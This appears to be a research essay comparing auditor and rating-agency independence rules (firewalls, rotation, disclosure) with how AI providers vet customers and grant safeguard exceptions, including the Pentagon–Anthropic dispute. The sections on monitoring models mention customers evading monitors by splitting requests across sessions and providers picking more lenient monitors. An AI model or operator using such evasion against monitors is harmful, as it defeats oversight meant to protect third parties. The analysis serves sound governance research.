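The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from selling most consulting to the companies it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit work. The firm can still sell tax advice to a company it audits if that company's audit committee approves in advance, and it can sell consulting to companies it doesn't audit.

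The evidence that consulting fees corrupted audits is weaker than the ban's reputation suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from consulting were less willing to warn that a client might not survive. They found no significant link between auditors' willingness to warn and their consulting fees, audit fees or total fees.

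Such tests may be too weak to detect a real effect, a concern that *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises about this study and similar ones. Auditors are also unlikely to show leniency in survival warnings, because one who keeps quiet shortly before a bankruptcy is likely to be sued, which makes q × L unusually large. Approving a doubtful accounting entry at a healthy company is much safer for the auditor. The Indian rating agencies are a better reason to consider bans, because they kept firewalls between rating and consulting and still favored firms that bought both.

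Britain tried a middle course between an ordinary firewall and a break-up. In 2019 its competition regulator proposed separating the audit and consulting arms of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) while leaving them under one brand. The firms did this voluntarily and finished in late 2024. The FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), from the country's audit regulator, sets the main rules:

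- A board chaired by outsiders, who also form its majority, oversees the audit practice.
- A committee made up only of these outsiders oversees audit partners' pay and promotion.
- Audit staff get no reward for sales they pass to the rest of the firm.
- At least 75% of the audit practice's revenue comes from audit work.
- The practice has its own profit and loss account and deals with the rest of the firm at market prices.

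The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) judges all four firms materially compliant for their 2025 financial years. The FRC fully assessed only two of them and accepted signed statements from the other two, as part of a trial in which full reviews alternate.

The separation's effect on audit quality is harder to establish. According to *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), a paper from the British audit policy group CPIA, inspection results improved over the last five years, and firms and their outside board members give the separation some of the credit. But in the same period firms also invested more in quality, adopted a new quality standard and faced a different style of supervision, and CPIA acknowledges that these effects are hard to tell apart. Its evidence comes mainly from the firms and the outsiders they appointed, some of whom warn against overstating their own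 influence. In January 2026 the government dropped the planned bill that would have backed the arrangement with legal powers.

The British scheme also leaves the audit fee in place, so an audit partner who no longer gains from a client's consulting budget still wants to keep the client. An audit practice also earns its own money, and CPIA reports that some practices now outperform the rest of their firm. An AI company's safety team, by contrast, is a cost, so whoever sets its budget can weaken vetting without mentioning a customer. If the number of flags doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers will dismiss more flags.

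### Rating agencies and their sales staff

The rating agencies' firewall comes closest to what an AI provider would need, because it separates people who sell a service from people who judge the buyer. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to stop sales considerations from influencing ratings. The SEC first proposed to bar anyone who sold an agency's services from also working on ratings or rating methods. Commenters objected that managers could still press analysts. A manager could base an analyst's bonus on market share, let investment bankers influence who rated their deals, or delay a stricter rating model for fear of losing business.

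The SEC responded in its 2014 final rule by barring an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who works on it, or on the method behind it, takes part in sales or "is influenced by sales or marketing considerations". The rule covers motives as well as job duties, though motives are much harder for an inspector to check. If a violation affects a rating, the SEC can suspend or revoke the agency's registration.

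The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.17g-5* (2021) bars analysts from rating companies whose securities they own. It also bars a credit-rating agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous financial year. Two customers each made up 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so a similar rule would have required an outsider, rather than Anthropic, to vet them in 2026.

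A case at S&P shows how a rating agency's sales staff can get around a firewall. In 2017, S&P gave an issuer preliminary feedback on a mortgage-backed security that turned out to contain a calculation error. Over five days, S&P's commercial staff repeatedly pressed the analysts to produce a rating that matched the feedback. They sent their messages through the compliance department, as company policy required, but some still contained sales arguments. The SEC (2022) found that the content, urgency and number of the messages had made the commercial staff participants in the rating. S&P reported itself and paid $2.5 million, about two hours of its parent company's revenue that year.

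Sidley's *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024) summarizes more cases from the SEC's 2023 inspections. At a large agency, a rating committee chair pushed colleagues towards higher ratings for business reasons. A colleague reported this through the compliance hotline, and the agency fired the chair and told the SEC. At a small agency, a senior manager stopped the compliance officer from enforcing a rule on meetings between analysts, sales staff and clients. The same agency judged analysts by how many rating actions they completed each week. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake by judging reviewers on how many flags they clear, since dropping a case is quicker than investigating it.

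These cases show that the rule catches some pressure, mostly when somebody inside the agency reports it. They don't show whether ratings became more accurate. Before the 2014 rule, Carrier Management (2013) reported that inspectors had found that four smaller agencies failed to keep analysis separate from business.

| Firewall | Reporting lines | Pay | Communication | Overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
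| 2003 analyst settlement (no longer in force) | Analysts didn't report to bankers | Bankers had no say | A chaperone attended | Bankers had no say in research |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | Bankers can't supervise analysts | Bankers have no say | Each firm designs its own barriers | Bankers can't review drafts |
| British audit separation | Audit has its own leadership and board | Outside board members oversee it | Auditors and consultants still work together | The board oversees strategy, not single audits |
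| Rating-agency sales rule | Sales staff can't work on ratings | Not regulated separately, but it can't let sales influence a rating | Allowed, unless it influences a rating | Nobody influenced by sales may take part |

### Who decides at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' main published policies explain who approves a new model much better than who approves an exception for a customer. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, leaves changes for government customers to "Anthropic's judgment" and doesn't name a person or team. The policies also don't specify whom account reviewers report to, what their bonuses depend on or who can reverse their decisions. Some companies may have good internal rules, but customers and regulators can't rely on rules they haven't seen.

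Microsoft's review of sensitive uses comes closest to a firewall among the better-known arrangements. Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could affect people's legal position or life opportunities, injure them or threaten their human rights. Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI, who don't work in sales, then review the case and can set conditions. The process covers customers' projects as well as Microsoft's own products. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report records more than 900 cases since 2019. In 2019 the company's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped.

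But project teams report their own projects, so they can describe them flatteringly or decide that they don't qualify. As of the 2024 report, Smith and the chief technology officer led the company's senior council on responsible AI. Both are serious people to lead it, but they also answer for the company's commercial results. Microsoft has not published rules on pay or on contact with sales staff, so its internal review has only some features of a firewall.

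OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of board directors and can halt the release of a model, which gives it strong power over OpenAI's executives. It doesn't decide whether a manufacturer's tax agent may stop questioning invoices. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group below the committee recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Company leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. This at least makes clear who can overrule whom on decisions about models, but it doesn't cover decisions about customers.

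Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, is even further from individual customers. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust can generally remove the directors it elects. It could therefore replace any who tolerated pressure on reviewers, if it learned of the pressure. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the chief executive, the sales team and the reviewers do.

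| Body | What it decides | Who sits on it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses review | Conditions on particular uses, including customers' projects | Employees outside sales | An internal review, partly a firewall |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommended safeguards for models | Employees | Internal advice that leaders can reject |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Whether a model's release may go ahead | Directors | Board oversight |
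| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills most board seats | Trustees without a financial stake | Oversight of the board |

Board oversight and a firewall can support each other. A firewall needs someone above the sales chief to enforce it, and in most companies that person is the chief executive, who wants both revenue and safety. John Coffee called the analyst settlement an "uneasy compromise" because it left analysts and bankers inside the same firms. A board committee could reduce this problem by approving the pay rules for reviewers, hearing their complaints directly and reading every case where an executive overruled them.

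### What reviewers know and what they own

The main objection to firewalls is that they block instructions from sales but don't remove reviewers' incentives to favor big customers. The reviewer who looks at the €40 million invoice can tell that a large multinational is a valuable client without an email from sales. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares, so every reviewer gains when the company earns more.

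The analyst settlement provides a partial answer. Analysts at the 12 banks surely knew which companies were important clients, because banks advertise the deals they work on, yet their bias disappeared. Knowing which clients are important seems to do much less harm once nobody rewards or punishes the reviewer for acting on it, though the fines probably also helped.

A reviewer's shares in the provider create little temptation in any individual case. Suppose a reviewer owns $3 million of shares in a provider worth $1 trillion. On the earlier assumptions, losing the manufacturing group would cost the provider $22.5 million in profit, or 0.00225% of its value. The reviewer's shares would lose about $68, so a $5,000 bonus for customer satisfaction would be a far bigger temptation.

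The objection is much stronger for general policy. If a stricter filter or a broader ban reduced the company's value by 5%, the same reviewer would lose $150,000. Staff who write the rules therefore have a financial interest in lenient ones, and a firewall around individual verdicts doesn't remove it. A provider could pay policy staff in cash instead of shares, but it would have to offer a lot to compete for them. Outside scrutiny of the rules is probably more realistic.

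Career hopes are harder to deal with. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks, the companies most likely to hire them. If a bank was a plausible future employer, an analyst's first earnings forecast of the year tended to be relatively high and the last one relatively low, which makes it easier for the bank to beat expectations. The analysts with the most biased forecasts were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. The forecasting pattern became stronger after the settlement, so restricting one source of influence may have made another more important.

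A tax specialist who reviews flags for an AI provider might likewise hope to work for one of its corporate clients, and a biologist might hope to work for a drug company. Requiring reviewers to wait before joining a client they had vetted would help, but it would also make the job less attractive, and a long wait would be unfair to people whose skills few other employers want.

### Letting facts through the firewall

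A reviewer who knows nothing about a customer will make bad decisions. The manufacturing group's subsidiary has only two employees, but perhaps forty people elsewhere in the group did its work. The account manager may know this, but a reviewer who can't ask might restrict a legitimate client, or give up and approve everything that looks vaguely plausible.

British audit firms told CPIA that the hardest part of separating their audit practices was deciding which tax and valuation specialists belonged inside them and what to charge for the rest. An AI provider could face the same problem, since its best expert on payments between subsidiaries may well work on the team that sells to finance departments.

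Wall Street's firewall may also have reduced the supply of research. In a statement reproduced by Mondo Visione, an SEC commissioner blamed the settlement for a "chilling effect" on coverage of small and fast-growing companies. Cook attributes the decline in coverage to several causes. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* cites evidence that an exceptionally large number of star analysts left the profession after banks changed how they paid them. Some of that loss may have been worthwhile, since the old pay rewarded analysts for winning banking business. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed studies and found that the settlement and related rules were generally associated with better recommendations.

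A provider could keep most of the useful information by having account managers submit it on a standard form. When the manufacturing group complains about its tax agent, the account manager would write down the change the client wants, who would use the agent, what work the subsidiary does and what evidence supports this. The form would have no space for the client's spending or its threats to leave. The reviewer could ask questions in writing, and the auditor could read the exchange later. The account manager would get one submission and a fixed date for the answer, to prevent a repeat of S&P's five days of emails.

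If sales staff disagreed with the verdict, they could appeal to a small panel outside the sales department. An executive who overruled the panel would have to sign a written explanation for a board committee. This needn't take up much of the board's time. If 250 large customers each asked for two changes a year, and executives overruled the panel on 2% of the requests, the committee would read ten files a year, few enough for an outside auditor to check them all.

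Small providers can't do much of this. At a company of 20 people, the founder may sell the product, write its rules and answer the complaints. The rating-agency rule lets the SEC exempt small agencies for which separation isn't appropriate, but four of the five most serious problems in the 2023 inspections came from small agencies. A small AI provider would do better to send doubtful cases involving large customers to an outside reviewer. One reviewer could serve many such companies, so it would lose little income if any one of them left.

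## Rotating the checker

A reviewer who never hears from the sales team can still grow friendly with a client after vetting it for years, or be reluctant to condemn something they approved last time. Rotation sets a date for someone else to take over. Under partner rotation, an audit firm replaces the person in charge of a client's audit after a fixed term but keeps the client. Under firm rotation, the client must hire a different firm.

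Partner rotation limits how long one person's career can depend on one client, but the firm can keep collecting the fees. It also works slowly. The partner who ran Enron's audit took over in 1997, so today's five-year US limit would probably not have forced a change before the company collapsed.

### What a fixed term does to incentives

In the earlier formula, a fixed term lowers V, the value of the future fees at stake, because the checker can lose only the fees left in its term.

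Suppose a client pays the checker $1 million a year, being strict adds a 30% chance of losing that client, and the expected penalty for being lenient is $1 million. In the first year of a ten-year term, nine years of fees are still to come, so being strict costs the checker $2.7 million on average. That is more than the penalty, so the checker does better by being lenient. By the seventh year only three years of fees remain, being strict costs $0.9 million, and the checker does better by being strict. With a four-year term, it would do better by being strict from the start.

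Rotation can also raise q, the chance of discovery, because a successor reads the old files and has less reason to defend them. If q rose from 5% to 15%, the expected penalty would be $3 million, and strictness would be more profitable than leniency even in the first year of the ten-year term.

The main objection to rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know where the client's problems are, and one with a short term has less reason to spend money finding out. An auditor in its last year might also go easy on a finance director who could soon be buying its advice, because the ban on selling the company most kinds of consulting ends when the auditor loses the audit.

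*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, describes theoretical models that reach opposite conclusions about how auditors behave under rotation. One predicts that auditors plan their worst work for the end of the term, and another that they become stricter as the end approaches. In a third, by Gietzmann and Sen, firm rotation is worth its costs only in thin markets, where a few clients are very important to each auditor. AI auditing is an extremely thin market, which is a good argument for rotation, but it also means few auditors are available to take over.

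### Who has to rotate

| Rule | Limit for the individual | Limit for the firm | Who picks the next firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US auditors since 2003 | Five years, then five away | None | The company |
| Italian auditors, 2006–2012 | Six years | Nine years | The company |
| EU auditors since 2016 | Seven years, then three away | Ten years, with extensions, then four away | The company, after a tender it runs |
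| EU rating agencies since 2013 | Four years for a lead analyst | Four years, for one kind of product | The issuer |

The European Union's audit law covers listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states can let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it holds a public tender after ten, or up to 24 if it adds a second firm and the two audit jointly. Dropping the auditor for less than four years doesn't reset the limit, according to guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators. The outgoing firm has to share its recent reports with its successor.

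But the company still chooses the successor. Its audit committee must normally recommend at least two candidates and justify its preference. The law therefore ends each relationship, but a reputation for leniency can still help an auditor win new clients.

The United States considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms, then dropped the idea. In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on such a rule, and its chair, James Doty, argued in the announcement that any serious discussion had to consider "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". Companies, audit committees and accounting firms objected strongly. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The bill never became law, but Doty said in February 2014 that the board was no longer actively pursuing the project (WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory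 Rotation Project*).

The EU's rotation rule for rating agencies is so narrow that regulators have learned almost nothing from it. In 2011 the European Commission proposed rotation for issuer-paid ratings in general, but the law passed in 2013 applied it only to re-securitizations, which are bundles made from pieces of other bundles of loans, and exempted small agencies. Banks had largely stopped issuing these products after the financial crisis, and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019, so the rule seems to have rarely applied.

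### Firm rotation in Italy and the Netherlands

Italy introduced firm rotation in 1975 and has the longest record. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors charged 16% less than normal in their first year, although they worked 17% more hours, and later more than recovered the discount. Outgoing auditors charged 7% extra in their final year, but the study found no sign that they did less work. Companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. The study concludes that the evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

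Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied Italian listed companies from 1985 to 2004, when auditors served three-year terms that companies could renew twice. Auditors were less tolerant of optimistic accounting in the third term than in the first two. The formula predicts this, since an auditor in its last term has no reappointment to win.

Both studies found better audits late in the nine years, but they explain the improvement differently. If auditors improve because they have learned the client's business, rotation discards that knowledge. If they improve because they will soon be replaced, rotation causes the improvement, and shorter terms might make it happen sooner. The Italian data can't fully separate these explanations, because an auditor in its eighth year is both experienced and about to leave.

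Learning should help most in the first few years and the deadline should matter most after the last renewal, so the stricter accounting in the third term fits the deadline explanation better. But 58% of the audit partners whom Italy's market regulator suspended between 1992 and 2004 were in their first three years with the client, which suggests that inexperience is also a problem. That figure is ambiguous, because an auditor seeking renewal might also make more deliberate concessions in those years.

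Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, tried to separate the effect of changing the audit firm from that of changing the audit partner. They studied Italy, which from 2006 required companies to change both, on different schedules. A new partner was associated with a 26–36% improvement in the study's accounting measures. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement, and investors appeared to trust earnings less after a change of firm.

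The simplest explanation is that the benefits of a new person cancel out the costs of a new firm. But Horton and colleagues point out that partner rotation may work only because firm rotation is coming. A partner who knows that a rival firm will soon read the files has more reason to correct a colleague's old mistakes. Italy had no period with partner rotation alone, so the study couldn't test this.

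Evidence from the Netherlands casts doubt on the idea that auditors get stricter just before they leave. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) examined 114 listed companies over the financial years 2012–2016, 74 of which changed auditors, mostly in anticipation of a Dutch rule that never took effect. Contrary to the paper's prediction, the odds that a company issued a profit warning or wrote down an asset in an outgoing auditor's last year were about a third of the odds in other years.

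This result is weak evidence of leniency because it rests on 48 cases, and companies issue profit warnings for many reasons unrelated to auditors. Companies could also choose when to switch auditors within the period, and may have preferred a quiet year. In the accompanying survey, 70% of respondents agreed that the EU rules reduced excessive familiarity, but only 39% thought they improved audits, and 35% disagreed.

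Firm rotation hasn't done much to increase the choice of auditors either. The EU hoped it would help smaller firms compete with the Big Four. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) compares the affected companies with unlisted European companies, American companies and Italy, where rotation was already in force. It estimates that concentration fell little or not at all. Frequent tenders may suit large firms, which can better afford to prepare bids.

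### Partner rotation in the US and China

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from American regulators to track which partner ran each audit for about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms from 2008 to 2014. They found that, on average, audits didn't get worse over a partner's five years with a client, and they saw little sign that a new partner improved them.

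The 2017 draft, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, compares each client with itself over time on many measures of audit quality, including accruals, restated accounts and inspectors' findings. The test on total accruals could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year, so the study probably didn't miss a large effect.

Companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived, as one would expect if new partners find old errors. But the share of accounts that later needed correcting didn't vary with the partner's tenure. New partners may therefore have raised q slightly without making anyone more careful beforehand.

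By contrast, *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that rotation improved audits in China. It used unusually direct evidence, the adjustments auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Adjustments were more common in the departing partner's final year and the new partner's first. The departing partner presumably wanted to leave nothing embarrassing for the successor to find, and the successor looked at the accounts afresh.

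The two countries' results may both be right. American auditors already face regular inspections and expensive lawsuits, so rotation has less to improve. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese companies and found that audits improved for three years after rotation. The gains were largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing auditors, and absent where legal institutions were stronger. The measures also differ, and an American study of draft accounts might find more adjustments too, since adjustments never appear in the published figures.

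Rotation can also change less than intended. For large American clients, the incoming partner often works alongside the outgoing one before taking over. This "shadowing" preserves knowledge, but it also lets the old partner defend past judgments to the new one. CUHK Business School reports that in China, close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors have raised doubts about whether rotation works.

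AI providers and evaluators are probably more like auditors in the Chinese provinces with weak courts than like American auditors, because few people inspect their verdicts and lawsuits over them are rare. That makes rotating individuals worth trying, and it would cause little disruption. An evaluator could change the person who leads its work on each provider, and a provider could change the reviewer who handles the manufacturing group's flags, without either organization losing its records.

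### Three kinds of rotation in AI

Replacing a whole organization or model is harder, and the word "rotation" could describe three quite different changes:

| What changes | Who is being checked | Who usually picks the successor | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside evaluator | The provider | The provider, unless a regulator or fund does | The provider picks an easier evaluator |
| The monitoring model | The customer | Whoever runs the monitor, or the customer | The new monitor flags less |
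| The AI provider | The customer | The customer | The customer leaves because of a refusal |

When a company chooses both when to change its checker and who comes next, rotation becomes opinion shopping, in which the company looks for a checker who will give the answer it wants. Customers normally make both choices when they change AI provider. If a provider restricts the manufacturing group's tax agent after the €40 million invoice, the group can move the work elsewhere and describe this as avoiding dependence on one supplier. The new provider looks at the group afresh, but without the payroll, the old flags or any reason to be suspicious.

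Auditing rules make this kind of move harder. An American auditor has to question its predecessor before accepting a new client, and a listed company must publicly report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. AI providers have no comparable duty. A business that buys from two of them can even send each request to whichever is more likely to comply.

A short handover note could help. In it, the previous provider could report, for instance, that it restricted an agent over a suspected backdated agreement. Such notes would need strict limits, because an unproven accusation could follow an innocent customer from provider to provider, and competitors who agreed on which customers to refuse might break competition law. Forcing customers to change provider every few years wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still choose the next one.

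### Three evaluators for four providers

Rotating outside evaluators is closest to what auditors do. Suppose three organizations, A, B and C, are able to audit frontier providers, and four providers need audits. Each term lasts two years, and an evaluator must then stay away for four, as an EU audit firm must. A regulator could set this schedule:

| Provider | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Years 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
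| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | A | B | C |

The schedule starts again in year 7, and every evaluator returns after exactly four years. Much of the benefit comes from having a regulator assign the evaluators rather than from rotating them.

The schedule leaves no room for staffing limits, conflicts of interest or gaps in expertise. In each term one evaluator has two providers, so A needs twice as many auditors in years 1–2 as in years 3–6. If C has a conflict of interest with provider 3, A and B have to alternate there, and each returns after only two years. If only A and B can test for biological risks, the same happens at every provider for that part of the audit. If only one organization can do a particular test, rotation is impossible for that test.

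A two-year term is also short. If a new evaluator needs three months to learn a provider's systems, an eighth of all auditing time goes to learning. Italian audits were worse for three years after a change of firm, and if AI audits followed the same pattern, evaluators would always leave before quality recovered. AI may differ, because models change so fast that much of an evaluator's knowledge soon goes out of date anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. But knowledge of who makes decisions, where the logs are and which questions staff avoid should last longer.

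Four-year terms would waste less time, and even if C closed down, A and B could alternate and each still stay away for four years. However, a successor might not find an error from the first year until the fifth, long after the provider had retired the model. Back-checks during the term could find such errors sooner without requiring anyone to start again.

A small group of evaluators would also get to know each other. In the schedule, B always inherits A's files, C inherits B's and A inherits C's. Each might overlook its predecessor's mistakes in the hope that its own successor will do the same. With only two evaluators, the temptation would be stronger because they would review each other directly.

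Evaluators could instead work together at each provider and take turns leading. Similarly, the EU lets companies keep an auditor longer if they add a second. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests consortia to combine scarce expertise. Working together would preserve knowledge and make it harder for one evaluator to hide a bad finding, but all three would stay close to the provider. Because there are so few evaluators, assigning them and rotating the people in charge looks more realistic for now than replacing whole organizations every two years.

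### When the checker is software

The company that runs a monitoring model has a motive to seek work from the client and keep its fees. The model has no such motive, so replacing it under the same company is like rotating the audit partner but keeping the firm. Limiting the fees at stake requires replacing the company.

Switching to a new model could still help. A customer who has learned that the old monitor misses requests split over four sessions would have to find another weakness, unless the new model has the same one. Nobody appears to have published data on what such rotation costs or achieves, so the rest of this argument relies on reasoning.

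Rotating monitors should cost less than rotating auditors because the old monitor can keep working while staff correct the new one's mistakes. On the earlier estimate for the manufacturing group, running a second, equally expensive monitor for a month would add roughly $37,500 to $62,500. Staff could also keep a copy of the old monitor and rerun it years later to see why it passed a case, instead of relying on memory as a retired audit partner must.

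But a month is too short to show which monitor is better, because a client whose agents carry out 100 prohibited tasks a year would produce only about eight in that time. The new monitor could instead review a year of old logs. Based on the earlier figures for shared errors, it would find about half of the tasks that the old one missed. This works only if someone has kept the logs, and contracts for zero data retention prevent that.

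Software can also carry over old habits more faithfully than people do. The outgoing monitor's instructions might include an exception for the group's management fees, on the grounds that they are routine. Copying the instructions would keep the new monitor from raising the same false alarms, but would also direct it to ignore the €40 million invoice. Someone independent should review each exception before the new monitor receives it, or let the new monitor run without the exceptions for a while.

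Running two monitors on the same traffic also tempts the provider to choose the more lenient one, because it can see which flags its largest customers less. An audit client, by contrast, can only guess how lenient a new auditor will be. A regulator or common fund could instead choose the new monitor by its results on planted cases, before the provider has seen what it flags on real customers.

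## Disclosing safeguards changed for particular customers

An exception written into a monitor's instructions can outlast the monitor, and often nobody outside the provider knows about it. A disclosure rule would let providers keep changing safeguards for particular customers but require them to report the changes. In the earlier formula, this does not change V or d. It raises q, the chance that someone catches leniency, but only if the recipients can understand and act on the reports.

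### What a provider could disclose, and to whom

A provider's published rules can state that exceptions exist without disclosing any of them. Readers then know that the standard policy doesn't apply to everyone, but not how many exceptions there are. A provider discloses more if it describes a class of exceptions, such as looser filters for verified security researchers, and explains who qualifies and what stays blocked. It discloses the most if it publishes an entry for each customer with an exception.

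| Who receives it | What they could do with it | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Compare providers and object to a policy | Outsiders can't judge individual cases, and customers' names would help attackers |
| A regulator | Order a change or impose a fine | The government may be the customer |
| An auditor | Test whether big customers get easier terms | The provider may be paying the auditor |
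| People affected | Complain, sue or take precautions | The provider often doesn't know who they are |

Anthropic already requires businesses to tell individuals when AI helped produce certain high-risk advice or decisions about them. Businesses could similarly tell them when the provider had loosened a safeguard. This might work for a patient or a loan applicant, but it wouldn't work for the manufacturing group's €40 million invoice, whose victims would be a country's taxpayers.

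### What Anthropic and Microsoft publish

The clause on government customers in Anthropic's usage policy discloses only that exceptions may exist. Its wording is the same as in the June 2024 policy.

Anthropic also described one class of exceptions that year, in an announcement about its Claude 3 models. Selected agencies could use the models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting sabotage campaigns. Anthropic's bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied. This is a good model for public disclosure because readers can see which restrictions changed and which stayed in place.

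By January 2026 the exceptions were broader. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy that covered the Pentagon's use of Claude also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 announcement, because a lawful military operation might not count as "malicious". But few readers of that announcement would have guessed that Claude could be used to attack foreign networks.

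The order also describes a change to monitoring in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. Anthropic therefore relies on the contract to limit what the Pentagon does, and can't see directly whether the Pentagon complies. This change isn't in the list of permitted uses, although it may matter more than any item there.

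Some exceptions correct a safeguard that was too strict. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the refusals. The CDC fights epidemics, so it has obvious reasons to ask about pathogens. A rule that treated every exception as suspicious would be wrong in this case.

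Microsoft sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud service. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before Azure's filters act on it, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Customers can also apply to change abuse monitoring, and the criteria for turning it off are stricter for some advanced models.

Microsoft explains that software normally scores a customer's traffic for signs of abuse, an AI model may review what the software flags, and an authorized employee can look at cases the model can't settle. With modified monitoring, no employee looks at those cases, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. The usual reason for the change is confidentiality, and a hospital or law firm might well need it.

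Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or those in an eligible program, can apply for either change. This restriction makes some sense because Microsoft knows these customers better, but it also bears on independence. Companies usually assign account teams to customers that spend a lot, so the customers able to ask for weaker safeguards are probably also the most valuable ones. Microsoft's terms describe how to apply but don't include the number of customers approved, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

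Programs for security and biology researchers give more people a chance to qualify. Anthropic has two, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one for life scientists. Approved institutions get detailed answers that could be used for either medicine or weapons, but filters still block material on how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. One entry giving a program's criteria and number of members would be nearly as informative as hundreds of identical entries.

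### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon's attempt to change Anthropic's safeguards is unusually well documented because it ended in court. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls this highly unusual contract language. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

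On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also made nearly the opposite threat, that the government might declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

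Anthropic refused in a public statement. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. A federal appeals court later said the reason was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

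Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the first law. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. The court also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed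 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

The Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September 10, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the Pentagon had started to use frontier models tuned for the military. Such tuning could change what a model refuses, and so change the safeguards for one customer even if the contract and filters stay the same.

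Defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential military technology shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of it, because commanders can't plan around a tool that may come with new conditions. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

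The case shows that a customer's power over a provider can greatly exceed its own spending. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions. Under the formula, a company that cared only about money would have given in, unless it expected giving in to lose it even more. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits that its chief executive was defending in public, and it couldn't have dropped them quietly. Publicity may have made the company firmer, but the company may also have publicized those limits because it already cared most about them.

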